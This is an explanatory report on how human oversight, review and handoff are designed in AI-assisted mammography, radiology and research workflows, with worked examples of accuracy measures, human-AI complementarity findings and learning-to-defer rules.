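# Human-AI collaboration in scientific and clinical work: how oversight and handoff are designed

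## What a human-AI workflow is and how it is judged

In a human-AI workflow, a trained person and an AI model (software that has learned from examples to classify, predict or write) each do part of the same job. Hospitals use these workflows to read scans and write clinical notes. Research groups use them to screen papers and, more recently, to run whole projects with AI agents, which are models that use tools and choose their own next action over the many steps of a task. The person is usually there to catch the model's errors, and whether they can depends a good deal on how the work reaches them.

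### One mammogram, from image to decision

One well-documented example is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a breast screening trial in southwest Sweden. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure the radiologists followed.

A radiographer takes two X-ray views of each breast, and the hospital's image archive sends them to a program called Transpara. This is a handoff, a point at which work or a decision passes from person to model or from model to person. Transpara gives the examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of all examinations at each level. The examination is then handed back to people, and its score determines how many radiologists read it, one for a score of 1 to 9 and two for a score of 10. Without AI, every examination in this programme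 gets two readers.

The radiologist can see the score in the worklist. For scores of 8 to 10, the software also marks suspicious regions on the images. The radiologist reads the images without the marks before turning them on, which creates another, smaller handoff within the reading. When the score is 10, a second radiologist reads the same images and can see the first assessment. A reader can clear the woman, recall her for further tests, ask for new images, or refer her case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide jointly. Under the trial's instructions, readers were to recall the riskiest 1%, except for obvious false positives. If Transpara fails to process the images, the examination gets ordinary double reading.

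The radiologist is the reviewer, the person who checks a model's output before it takes effect. Clearing a woman whose images carry a mark is an override, a decision to replace or reject the model's output. Sign-off is a named person's formal approval of an output, after which others act on it. Oversight is broader and covers a person's power and duty to inspect, correct, reject or stop what a model does. Under the oversight rule in the EU's AI Act, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, it includes the ability to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) repeats a more demanding test from earlier work: an effective overseer needs control over the outcome, enough understanding of the system, self-control, and the willingness to do the job attentively.

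Oversight in MASAI is uneven by these standards. Radiologists examine every woman's images, but nobody approves the score used to assign those images to one reader instead of two. The design partly compensates for this because only radiologists with more than two years of experience may read alone, and they can ask for a consensus meeting if they have doubts.

Other programmes arrange the same job differently. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes software used in Germany that tags some examinations as normal in the worklist. If the software rates an examination highly suspicious, it shows an alert only after the radiologist has judged the images unsuspicious, and the radiologist must accept or reject the alert. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes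 ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which the software acted as an extra reader and the radiologists did not see its results. An examination with a high enough score went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

### Four basic arrangements

Most workflows in clinics and laboratories combine a few basic arrangements. MASAI combines two of them, using Transpara both to sort the examinations and to advise the people who read them.

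| Arrangement | What the person sees | What the person decides | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model sorts cases | The cases on each list, often with a risk score | The finding in each case that reaches a person, rarely the sorting itself | The sorting stands, and cases that the model may close by itself stay closed |
| The model advises | The original case and the model's suggestion, together or in turn | The finding, and whether to follow the suggestion | The suggestion has no effect |
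| The model drafts for approval | A finished text, with or without the material behind it | Whether to approve, edit or reject it | The draft waits, unused |
| The model works through a long task with checkpoints | The work so far, or a summary of it | Whether to continue, change direction or stop | The agent waits or carries on, depending on the settings |

When the adviser is a chatbot, the person's question also affects the answer they get. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* (Hunton, The and Ilgen, 2026) divides a consultation into decisions about whether to use the tool, how to phrase the question, how to interpret the answer and whether to act on it. A doctor who leaves out an important symptom may get a fluent answer to the wrong question. When the AI writes a draft, the person's work comes at the end. *Clinical AI in Radiology* describes the radiologist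 reviewing and editing the model's output before it enters the patient's record.

So far, long tasks are mostly found in science. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) compares several agent systems by who performs each activity and, separately, who has authority over what happens next. In AutoResearchClaw, agents run the research pipeline, and at planned checkpoints a researcher reviews the work and decides whether it proceeds. In Co-Scientist, agents generate and rank hypotheses, and a scientist selects which ones go to the laboratory. The separation matters because an agent with the role of critic may find a serious flaw but have no authority to stop the work.

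### In the loop and on the loop

These workflows are often described as having a human in the loop or a human on the loop. A human in the loop must approve an output before it takes effect, while a human on the loop supervises, and can intervene in, a system that acts by itself. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the person in the loop a gate and the person on the loop a switch. Their test is whether any output could take effect if the person were absent. If none could, the person is a gate; otherwise, the person is at most a switch. A small change of settings can move someone from one role to the other. For example, software that orders a blood test once a doctor approves has a human in the loop, but if it orders the test unless the doctor objects within ten minutes, the doctor is on the loop.

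Usage is inconsistent, though. *Human Agency and Oversight* defines "in the loop" as the capability to intervene in every decision, which would only make a switch on Baum and Laux's test. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, keep "on the loop" for staff who review what the AI has already done, whereas Baum and Laux also include live monitoring and limits that a person sets in advance. Some of the confusion probably comes from the history of the older phrase, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces to three separate fields: aviation, autonomous weapons, and machine learning, where people's interactions with a system help to train it.

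Even with an agreed definition, a reader can't tell from either phrase what the person checks. The MASAI radiologist is in the loop for the decision to recall, since there is no result without a reading, but at best on the loop for the sorting. A radiologist who studies every image and one who glances at the score and clicks are both "in the loop." Baum and Laux accept that a mandatory sign-off is a gate however routine it becomes, and that two people in the same position may differ in whether they form their judgment independently or through the model.

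The sources disagree about how much oversight human approval provides. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) ranks in-the-loop control as the strongest kind, though it adds that high volume turns approval into rubber-stamping. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) holds that routine approval provides no oversight. I think the two positions are closer than they seem, because requiring approval gives a person great power over an output but doesn't ensure that they pay attention to it.

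Zheng and colleagues write that approval in science is substantive when the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation. When an agent takes a long series of actions, approving each one is not feasible, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out, so the designer has to choose when to involve a person.

### What the measures mean

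Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. It is very misleading when the condition is rare. Suppose 1,000 women attend screening and 6 have cancer, close to the rate Eisemann and colleagues recorded in Germany. The table compares a careful reader with someone who clears every woman without looking. Apart from the cancer rate, the numbers are invented.

| | Careful reader | Clears everyone |
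|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, of 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Healthy women recalled, of 994 | 20 | 0 |
| Correct decisions, of 1,000 | 979 | 994 |
| Accuracy | 97.9% | 99.4% |
| Sensitivity | 83% | 0% |
| Specificity | 98% | 100% |

The person who finds no cancer has the higher accuracy because healthy women outnumber ill ones 994 to 6. Sensitivity, the share of true cases that a test detects, shows the problem with this measure, since the careful reader detects 5 of the 6 cancers and the other person detects none. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the test correctly clears, which is 974 of 994 for the careful reader. The two need to be reported together because recalling more women can raise sensitivity but also produces more false alarms. Even the careful reader's recalls are mostly false alarms, as only 5 of the 25 women recalled have cancer.

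Sensitivity also takes a long time to measure. When readers miss a cancer, the woman gets a clear result, and doctors discover the error only if they later diagnose an interval cancer. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, define an interval cancer as one that screening did not detect and that is found between two screening rounds, or within two years of the last scheduled round. Early reports therefore tend to give the detection rate, the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened, which does not count missed cancers.

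Time per case is also difficult to measure. Lång and colleagues measured workload by counting readings, including those at consensus meetings. Halving the number of readings may not halve the hours, because the remaining readings may take longer. Eisemann and colleagues recorded reading times, but only for examinations in the AI group, because they had no technical means of timing the others. For research workflows, Zheng and colleagues want the count to include "hidden repair", the unrecorded correction work that people do.

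Trust is a person's belief that the model is reliable, while reliance is following it. A doctor may distrust a model but follow it anyway because the clinic is busy, so a questionnaire about trust cannot replace a record of what the doctor did. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the model's output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

Agreement rates do not measure how well people review a model's answers. If a model gives the right yes-or-no answer in 90 of 100 cases, two reviewers can each accept 90 of its answers and get different results. One who overrides the 10 errors ends with 100 correct decisions, while one who accepts the errors and overrides 10 correct answers ends with 80. Similarly, Poursoltan and colleagues note that few edits to a draft may mean that the model wrote well or that the clinician barely read the text. Only an independent check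 of the answers can distinguish skilled review from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough regard to contrary evidence.

### What each type of study can show

In a vignette study, clinicians judge written cases instead of treating patients. Researchers can give every participant the same case, plant an error in the model's advice, and assign the advice at random to isolate its effect on clinicians' judgment. But the case writer has already selected the relevant facts, and no patient is waiting. Hunton and colleagues warn that a model's success on exam-style questions does not establish competence in real clinical decisions, and similar caution seems right for clinicians' performance on written cases.

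In reader studies, several radiologists read the same set of real, archived images with and without the model, and researchers can also run the model alone on that set. All three results are needed to test for complementarity, where person and model together outperform either alone. The sets often contain far more cancers than radiologists would see in a normal working day, which may change how they read. Eisemann and colleagues also point out that if only the software finds an old image suspicious, nobody followed that woman up at the time, so her true outcome is uncertain. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* concludes that studies of historical data have limited ability to assess how AI may influence clinical practice.

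In a randomized trial in practice, chance decides which real cases get the model. In MASAI, the image archive assigned each examination to a group after the radiographer had taken the images, and neither the woman nor the radiographer knew which group it was in. The radiologists did know, and rolled a die before each session to choose which group to read. Such a comparison supports a claim about the whole workflow, including its effects on patients. It does not show which part was responsible for the effects, because the AI group in MASAI got the scores, the marks, the reduced second reading and the recall instruction together. Trials of different combinations are also hard to pool. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* calculates a pooled figure for three prospective studies but advises against using it, because the studies addressed different questions. Zheng and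 colleagues suggest isolating one component of a research workflow, such as a critic agent, by running the system with and without it, on the same model and a comparable computing budget.

A before-and-after study compares results from before and after a clinic adopts a model. It is cheap and uses ordinary records, but patients, staffing and habits change over the same months. The model can also distort the statistics used to judge it. If it warns that a patient will deteriorate, and nurses act on the warning and the patient recovers, the records contain a warning with no deterioration after it. Poursoltan and colleagues note that a useful model may therefore appear to be getting worse. They prefer randomization where feasible and otherwise recommend designs such as a staggered introduction, in which wards still waiting for the model provide a comparison.

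The problem remains when users are compared with non-users over the same period. In the German study, radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI-supported viewer, and some read the examinations tagged "normal" there and switched to their old software for the rest. This left more cancers among the examinations read without AI. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan and reweight the data to correct for this imbalance.

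## When a person and a model together outperform either alone

When a hospital has a person review a model's answers, the two together make fewer errors than the model alone only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce. This is difficult when the model is already accurate.

### Repaired and spoiled answers

Suppose a model is right with probability *a*. A reviewer sees every output and either accepts or replaces it. When the output is right, the reviewer wrongly overrides it at rate *o*. When it is wrong, the reviewer puts the correct answer in its place at rate *c*. The final decision is right if the model was right and the reviewer left the answer alone, or if the model was wrong and the reviewer fixed it. Adding the two probabilities gives

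joint accuracy = *a*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The model alone scores *a*. Subtracting that leaves (1 − *a*)*c* − *ao*, so the pair beats the model only if

(1 − *a*)*c* > *ao*

A reviewer and a model together are more accurate than the model alone if the reviewer corrects the model's wrong answers in more cases than they change its right answers to wrong ones. Complementarity also requires the pair to outperform the person working without the model.

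If a model is right in 90% of cases (*a* = 0.90), and a reviewer fixes 40% of its errors (*c* = 0.40) but wrongly rejects 5% of its right answers (*o* = 0.05), their joint accuracy is 89.5%, half a percentage point below the model alone. In 1,000 cases, the model gets 900 right and 100 wrong. The reviewer fixes 40 of the errors but spoils 45 of the right answers, which leaves 895 correct decisions.

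When right outputs outnumber wrong ones nine to one, a reviewer can introduce more errors than they fix, even if they rarely change a right output and usually correct a wrong one. The pair outperforms the model alone only if *o*, the share of right outputs the reviewer makes wrong, is below *c*(1 − *a*)/*a*, where *c* is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer corrects and *a* is the model's accuracy. This limit falls quickly as the model improves.

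| Model's accuracy | Wrong outputs in 1,000 | Repaired, if *c* = 0.40 | Highest tolerable *o* | Joint accuracy if *o* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 300 | 120 | 17.1% | 0.785 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 40 | 4.4% | 0.895 |
| 0.97 | 30 | 12 | 1.2% | 0.934 |

The same reviewer adds more than eight points to the weakest model and subtracts almost four from the strongest. In practice *c* and *o* would probably change too, because a better model's remaining errors may be harder to spot and people may override it less often.

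For yes-or-no questions, the condition requires more than half of overrides to be correct. In the worked example, 40 of 85 were correct, which is less than half. With more than two possible answers, a reviewer can also replace one wrong answer with another, which leaves the score unchanged.

A reviewer who is less accurate than the model can still help, but only by choosing selectively which outputs to override. Suppose someone would get 80% of yes-or-no cases right alone, makes errors unrelated to the model's, and always follows their own judgment. They correct 80% of the model's errors (*c* = 0.80) but also override 20% of its correct outputs (*o* = 0.20), so the joint accuracy is 0.80, the same as without the model. To do better than a 90% accurate model, this person needs some idea of which outputs to doubt.

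*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists several ways in which people lower a system's performance. They can raise *o* by rejecting a correct recommendation because they don't understand it, or by intervening in work the AI already does better. They can also lower *c* by growing less vigilant after a run of accurate outputs. The paper also warns that the AI may add little independent information. If the person and the model tend to make the same mistakes, each can correct fewer of the other's.

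### Results pooled across experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The experiments came from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Only part of this evidence is clinical. The tasks listed in MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) include diagnosing medical cases, but also classifying deepfakes and forecasting demand.

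The researchers expressed the experiments' 370 effect sizes as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. On average, human-AI pairs did worse than the better of the person and the model working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64).

These results are compatible because a strong model can improve a weaker person's performance without the pair matching the model alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call the gain over people alone "augmentation" and reserve "synergy" for what this report calls complementarity. An earlier draft called augmentation "weak synergy", but a referee objected, in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, that Google and PowerPoint also improve people's work in that sense. The distinction matters in medicine because a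 trial that compares doctors with and without AI can show augmentation, but not whether a doctor and AI together outperform the AI alone. That trial may still ask the right question where the law or safety requires a doctor anyway.

The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI performed better alone. The pair beat both when people alone outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

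Experiments that used the same interface and equally accurate AI had different results on different tasks. The AI was 73% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, while people were 55% accurate and the pair 69%. The AI was also 73% accurate at classifying bird images, but people were 81% accurate and the pair 90%. Per 100 hotel reviews, people therefore made four more of the AI's correct answers wrong than they corrected. Per 100 bird images, they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors.

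Results also depended on the kind of task. When pairs chose among fixed options, they did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When they created content, such as text or images, they did better (g = 0.19). The estimate for creation tasks rests on 34 effect sizes and the true effect could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. The researchers argue that creating something usually mixes insight with routine filling-in, so each partner can do part of the work. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice. Only three experiments assigned separate subtasks in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 is far too uncertain to rely on.

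Vaccaro and colleagues are cautious about applying these averages to a particular clinic. Their method excludes tasks that a person or an AI can't do alone. The participants ranged from doctors to students and crowdworkers, and the experimental set-ups may not resemble those in practical use. Results varied greatly between experiments, and the factors the researchers examined explain only part of the variation. Results also differed by publication year, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2022–23 studies alone showed no overall effect in either direction.

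One of the journal's referees raised the more basic objection that people supervise AI in high-stakes work largely because they fear rare, disastrous errors, which average performance hides. The researchers agreed that a person may be worth including if they prevent such errors, and proposed measures that weight each error by the harm it does. The condition above can include these weights. In the worked example, the reviewer repairs 40 answers and spoils 45, so the pair does less harm than the model alone if the average repaired error would have done at least 13% more harm than the average error the reviewer introduces. With the 97% model and the same *o*, the repaired errors would have to be about four times as harmful.

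People may not catch the unusual errors. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues in which a person and an AI together did not beat the AI alone on three difficult tasks. The study used examples unlike the AI's training data, where one might expect human judgment to help most.

### Newer evidence on generative AI

The experiments in the 2024 analysis mostly used older kinds of AI, so its finding might not hold for today's models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies.

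| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI studied | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Pair against people alone | g = 0.64 | g = 0.53 |
| Pair against the better of the two | g = −0.23 | g = −0.35 |
| Evidence for the stricter comparison | 370 effect sizes, 106 experiments | 171 effect sizes, 54 experiments |

The newer analysis is much larger, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, but few of those papers tested the AI alone. Removing eight outlying experiments shrank the loss against the better partner to −0.20, which was still statistically significant. The gain over people alone may be somewhat inflated, because smaller experiments tended to find larger gains.

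AI agents did most of the work, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. A second agent, built on a different company's model, agreed with 90% of the sampled screening decisions and 83% of the decisions made after reading the full paper. The researchers acknowledge that different models may still make similar errors. I would treat the exact figures as provisional, but their direction matches that of the earlier analysis, which people carried out.

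Pairs tended to do better in both comparisons when the person and the AI handled different subtasks. This association is exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. But it is consistent with the 2024 suggestion that the usual arrangement is a poor way to combine them, with the AI advising on a whole decision and the person making the final call.

Another possibility is that most experiments gave people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the 74 papers from the 2024 study and reports that most of the research overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether their decisions were right. Studies that gave this feedback showed tentatively better results. Feedback combined with explanations of the AI's output was associated with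 a gain over either partner alone, while explanations without feedback were associated with a loss. Feedback could plausibly help reviewers learn which outputs to override, but a comparison between studies can't establish that it caused the gain.

### Radiologists and an X-ray model

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied what goes wrong inside a decision, which pooled results show little about. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a revised version of a 2023 working paper, 227 professional radiologists read archived chest X-rays from Stanford's hospital system.

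The researchers showed the radiologists the X-ray in every case and varied whether they also showed them the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI was CheXpert, an academic model that uses only the image and gives a probability for each of several conditions. For each condition, the radiologist set a slider to the probability that the patient had it and said whether to treat or follow up.

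Radiologists differ a lot in skill, so the researchers compared each one's readings across conditions. Most participants (159) read 15 patients under each of the four conditions and never saw the same patient twice. Another 33 read every patient under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier one. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without AI and then again with it.

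The researchers scored the answers against the average judgment of five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai, because many of these conditions have no definitive test. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with an expert panel. The main results held under other scoring standards, including one that used only the clear-cut cases.

CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the AI alone scored 0.85, and a statistical combination of its predictions with the radiologists' judgments scored 0.88.

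The radiologists did not achieve this gain. Seeing the AI's predictions narrowed the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18.3%, but their agreement with the panel did not improve on average. The clinical history reduced their average deviation from the panel by 4.0%, so it gave them useful information that the AI lacked.

The average was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. AI predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and hurt when it gave a probability in the middle range. They also helped radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, and hurt those who would have been confident, correctly or not, that nothing was there. A person who combined the information properly could ignore a vague prediction, so extra information should never make their decisions worse on average.

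Agarwal and colleagues explain the losses with a model of how radiologists update their beliefs. It works with odds, the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. An ideal reader starts from the odds suggested by their own reading and multiplies them by the strength of the AI's evidence. They count only what the AI adds to what they already know. The researchers found that radiologists depart from this in two ways:

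- They give the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own, which the paper calls automation neglect.
- They treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both come largely from the same X-ray.

Underweighting the AI's prediction would not, by itself, make a radiologist's decisions worse than having no AI. The radiologist would adjust in the right direction, but not far enough, so whenever the AI changed their decision, the change would be correct. Double-counting can make them adjust too far.

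In an example with invented numbers, a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI's prediction, taken by itself, would multiply the odds by 6. But the AI is reacting mostly to the same shadow, so its prediction should multiply the radiologist's odds by only 1.5, which gives a correct probability of 27%. A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent evidence and gives it full weight arrives at 60%. One who treats it as independent but gives it half weight multiplies the odds by the square root of 6, about 2.4, and arrives at 38%. If follow-up is warranted only when the chance of disease is above one in three, this second radiologist orders an unnecessary test despite giving the AI too little weight.

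This finding complicates the usual concern about automation bias, that people rely too much on AI. Telling these radiologists to trust the AI more would correct the first mistake but could make the second worse. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a study of how people update their beliefs on AI recommendations, re-analyses the radiologists' data and also reports automation neglect, the tendency to give AI recommendations too little weight.

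### Giving whole cases to one or the other

The researchers then asked whether the AI alone, the radiologist alone, or the radiologist with access to the AI should decide each case, given the AI's prediction and the cost of a radiologist's time. If radiologists combined information correctly, there would be no reason to withhold the predictions from them. The AI would decide some cases alone, and radiologists would decide the rest with its help.

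Given how the radiologists actually behaved, the best policy sent most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who did not see its prediction, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that many more cases would go to assisted radiologists if radiologists could learn to avoid the mistakes. The policy also needs a deferral rule, by which the model passes some cases to a person, and such rules have their own problems.

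I find the explanation of the mistakes more persuasive than the policy as a general recommendation. The policy depends on one image-only model, whose original version dates from 2019, and a model that could read the clinical history might change who should get which case. The radiologists were also new to the tool and saw 50 example cases before starting, much less experience than months of daily use would give them.

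Evidence from practice suggests that reliance on AI changes with time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists while a hospital system introduced AI for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. Some still rejected half of them, while others accepted nearly all.

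The falling rejection rate could mean that radiologists had learned to stop rejecting correct findings, or that they had stopped catching wrong ones. In the terms used above, *o* and *c* may both have fallen. Patient mortality did not change, while the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. The paper interprets this as a better workflow without worse outcomes. But mortality is a blunt measure of diagnostic accuracy, and these results don't show whether radiologists working with the AI outperformed the AI alone.

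### Narrowing the person's options

Another design keeps the person in every decision but removes the options that the model rates as poor. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested it in a wildfire-fighting game. The forest is a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, the player picks one burning tile to extinguish, while the fire spreads at random to neighbouring tiles. The player's score is the number of healthy tiles left when the fire is out.

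An AI agent that has already learned the game scores every burning tile. The system rescales the scores so that the best tile gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then offers the player only the tiles whose scores are within a margin, ε, of the best. The player can take only the agent's first choice if ε is 0, but can choose any burning tile if ε is 1, effectively playing without the agent's help.

Suppose ε is 0.10. If four tiles score 1.00, 0.94, 0.60 and 0, the player chooses between the first two. If they score 1.00, 0.97, 0.93 and 0, the player chooses among three. People therefore get more freedom when the agent sees little difference between the options and less when it strongly prefers one. (The system also adds a small random boost to every score except the best, which makes the sets change gradually as ε changes.)

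The researchers choose the margin, ε, based on how well people play. Their search procedure splits the range from 0 to 1 in half and looks at the average result of games played at the midpoint of each half. It drops any interval that does clearly worse than the best, halves the others and repeats. This works because the random boost limits how much a small change in ε can change the average result. The subset is therefore calibrated to the people who use it. A margin based only on the agent's confidence would not account for how well people choose among the tiles they are offered.

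In the experiment, 1,600 people played 16,000 games with different margins. The agent was much better than people playing alone. With the best margin, around 0.1, people using the agent's support did 29.65% better than people without it and 2.31% better than the agent alone, measured roughly by the number of tiles lost to fire. The gain over the agent is small but statistically significant, whereas the pooled experiments usually found a loss when the AI outperformed the person, as it did here.

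Players here don't have to judge when to follow the model and when to rely on themselves, a skill that the usual explanation of complementarity says people must learn. The system sets how much freedom they have, and they pick the tile that looks best from those it offers, rather than accepting or rejecting a single recommendation. They can depart from the agent's first choice, but only for a tile that the agent rates almost as highly, which limits the damage from a bad override. They can still use knowledge that the agent lacks to choose among the remaining tiles.

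The range of margins includes one at which the agent always acts alone and one at which the person does. The best margin should therefore do at least as well on average as either alone, provided the researchers have enough data to find it, but it isn't guaranteed to do better than both.

The same restriction would have a serious drawback in a clinic, because the doctor couldn't choose the right treatment if it fell outside the subset. For that case, *c* is zero. The restriction also conflicts with oversight, if oversight means the power to reject an output. A button that reveals all the options would restore that power, but the doctor would then have to judge when to press it, which is the problem the design was meant to avoid.

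Finding the margin would also be harder. A game gives a score within minutes, and a bad margin does no real harm. A screening programme may not learn about a missed cancer for two years, and testing margins would mean giving some patients worse care. Straitouri and colleagues describe their game as a toy and call for studies of real tasks. They also say that high-stakes uses would need to account for safety and fairness, because their method optimises only the average result.

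## Dividing cases between the model and the person

In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment with chest X-rays, the best policy assigned most cases either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it. A hospital that wants to work this way has to decide who gets each case before anyone knows the right answer. One method is deferral, in which the model follows a rule for passing cases to a person instead of deciding them. Another is triage, which sorts cases by estimated risk to determine how much human attention each one gets, though a person may still see every case.

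### The deferral rule

A deferral system estimates how likely the model and the person are each to be wrong about a case. It passes the case to the person if the person's expected loss, plus a penalty for using their time, is lower than the model's expected loss.

A person's time has to be measured in the same units as errors. If a clinic would accept up to 50 readings to prevent one error, each reading counts as 0.02 errors. Suppose the model has a 12% chance of misreading an X-ray and the radiologist has a 7% chance. The expected loss is 0.12 if the model decides and 0.07 + 0.02 = 0.09 if the radiologist does, so the system passes the X-ray to the radiologist. If the radiologist's chance of error were 11%, the radiologist's expected loss would be 0.13 and the model would decide, even though the radiologist is slightly more accurate.

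Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the loss of the whole system as

L = E[ ℓ(x, y, h(x)) · 1{r(x) = 0} + ℓ_exp(x, y, m) · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

Here *x* is the information the model receives about the case, *y* is the correct answer, *h*(*x*) is the model's answer and *m* is the person's. The routing decision *r*(*x*) is 0 if the model's answer is used and 1 if the case goes to the person. 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, so each case adds only the loss from the answer that is used. E is the average over all cases.

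In the simplest version, a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs 0, and consulting the person costs an extra *c*(*x*). The average loss is then lowest if the system passes a case on whenever

P(model wrong | *x*) ≥ P(person wrong | *x*) + *c*(*x*)

The person may have information that the model lacks, such as what the patient said in the consulting room. The system can work without that information because it only needs to estimate how often the person gets similar cases right. The general formula can also weight errors differently, so that a missed cancer counts for more than a false alarm.

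### An example with 1,000 cases

Suppose a clinic can sort 1,000 cases into three groups. All the numbers here are invented.

| Group | Cases | Model's error rate | Person's error rate | Errors if the model decides | Errors if the person decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 700 | 1% | 2% | 7 | 14 |
| Medium | 200 | 8% | 8% | 16 | 16 |
| Hard | 100 | 30% | 15% | 30 | 15 |
| All | 1,000 | | | 53 | 45 |

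The model alone makes 53 errors and the person alone makes 45. If the model decides the easy and medium cases and passes only the hard ones to the person, they make 38 errors in total (7 on easy cases, 16 on medium and 15 on hard), and the person reads 100 cases instead of 1,000. The pair makes fewer errors than either alone, even though neither corrects the other's answers.

Passing a hard case from the model to the person prevents 0.15 errors on average, so preventing one error takes about seven readings. Passing these cases on is worthwhile if the clinic considers one prevented error worth that many readings. The medium cases stay with the model if reading them takes the person any effort at all, because the person is no better at them.

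The benefit depends on the difference between the model's and the person's error rates within a group of cases, so it can disappear even when the model's performance stays the same. If the person got 35% of the hard cases wrong, passing them on would produce 58 errors, five more than the model makes alone.

The example also assumes that the system recognises every hard case. Suppose it finds only 60 of the 100 and sends the person 40 easy cases by mistake. The person still reads 100 cases, but the expected number of errors rises from 38 to about 44, barely fewer than the person would make working alone.

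### Why the model's confidence is not enough

A simpler approach, called rejection learning, hands the person every case in which the model's confidence falls below a fixed level. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) shows that this is a special case of learning to defer, in which a constant penalty replaces the person's loss. The two approaches are equivalent if the person is equally reliable on every case, for example because they never make mistakes.

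People are better at some cases than others. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but performs badly on melanomas without pigment. A confidence threshold would send those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. Conversely, the model should hand over a case it is fairly sure about if the doctor knows that illness particularly well. Similarly, if a doctor's decisions are biased against a group of patients, a less biased model should hand over fewer of that group's cases.

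Madras and colleagues describe two ways to build a system that passes some cases to a person. The easier one adds two thresholds to an existing model that gives each case a score between 0 and 1. The model answers "no" below the lower threshold and "yes" above the upper one, and passes everything in between to the person. The designers can use the person's record to choose the thresholds, but the system still treats all cases with the same score alike. The other approach also gives the details of each case to the part of the system that routes cases, so it can learn which types the person judges well and which they judge poorly.

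Mozannar and Sontag train the model by treating "pass it on" as one more possible answer. For each case, training rewards the correct diagnosis and, if the expert got the case right, also rewards passing it on. The designers can change the relative weight of the cases the expert got right to make the model pass cases on more or less often.

This method needs data that many clinics don't have. Each training case has to include the information available to the model, the expert's decision and the correct answer. The correct answer has to come from a source other than the expert, or the expert would always appear to be right. In cancer screening, that can mean waiting years to learn which cancers the readers missed.

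Estimating a person's error rate on a particular type of case also takes many cases. If a radiologist gets 15 of 100 hard cases wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 9% to 23%, and for a rare condition there may be far fewer than 100 cases. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, since their errors tend to follow common patterns. But in a study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, radiologists differed greatly in how often they rejected the AI's findings, which suggests that a pooled estimate could be wrong for the radiologist on duty.

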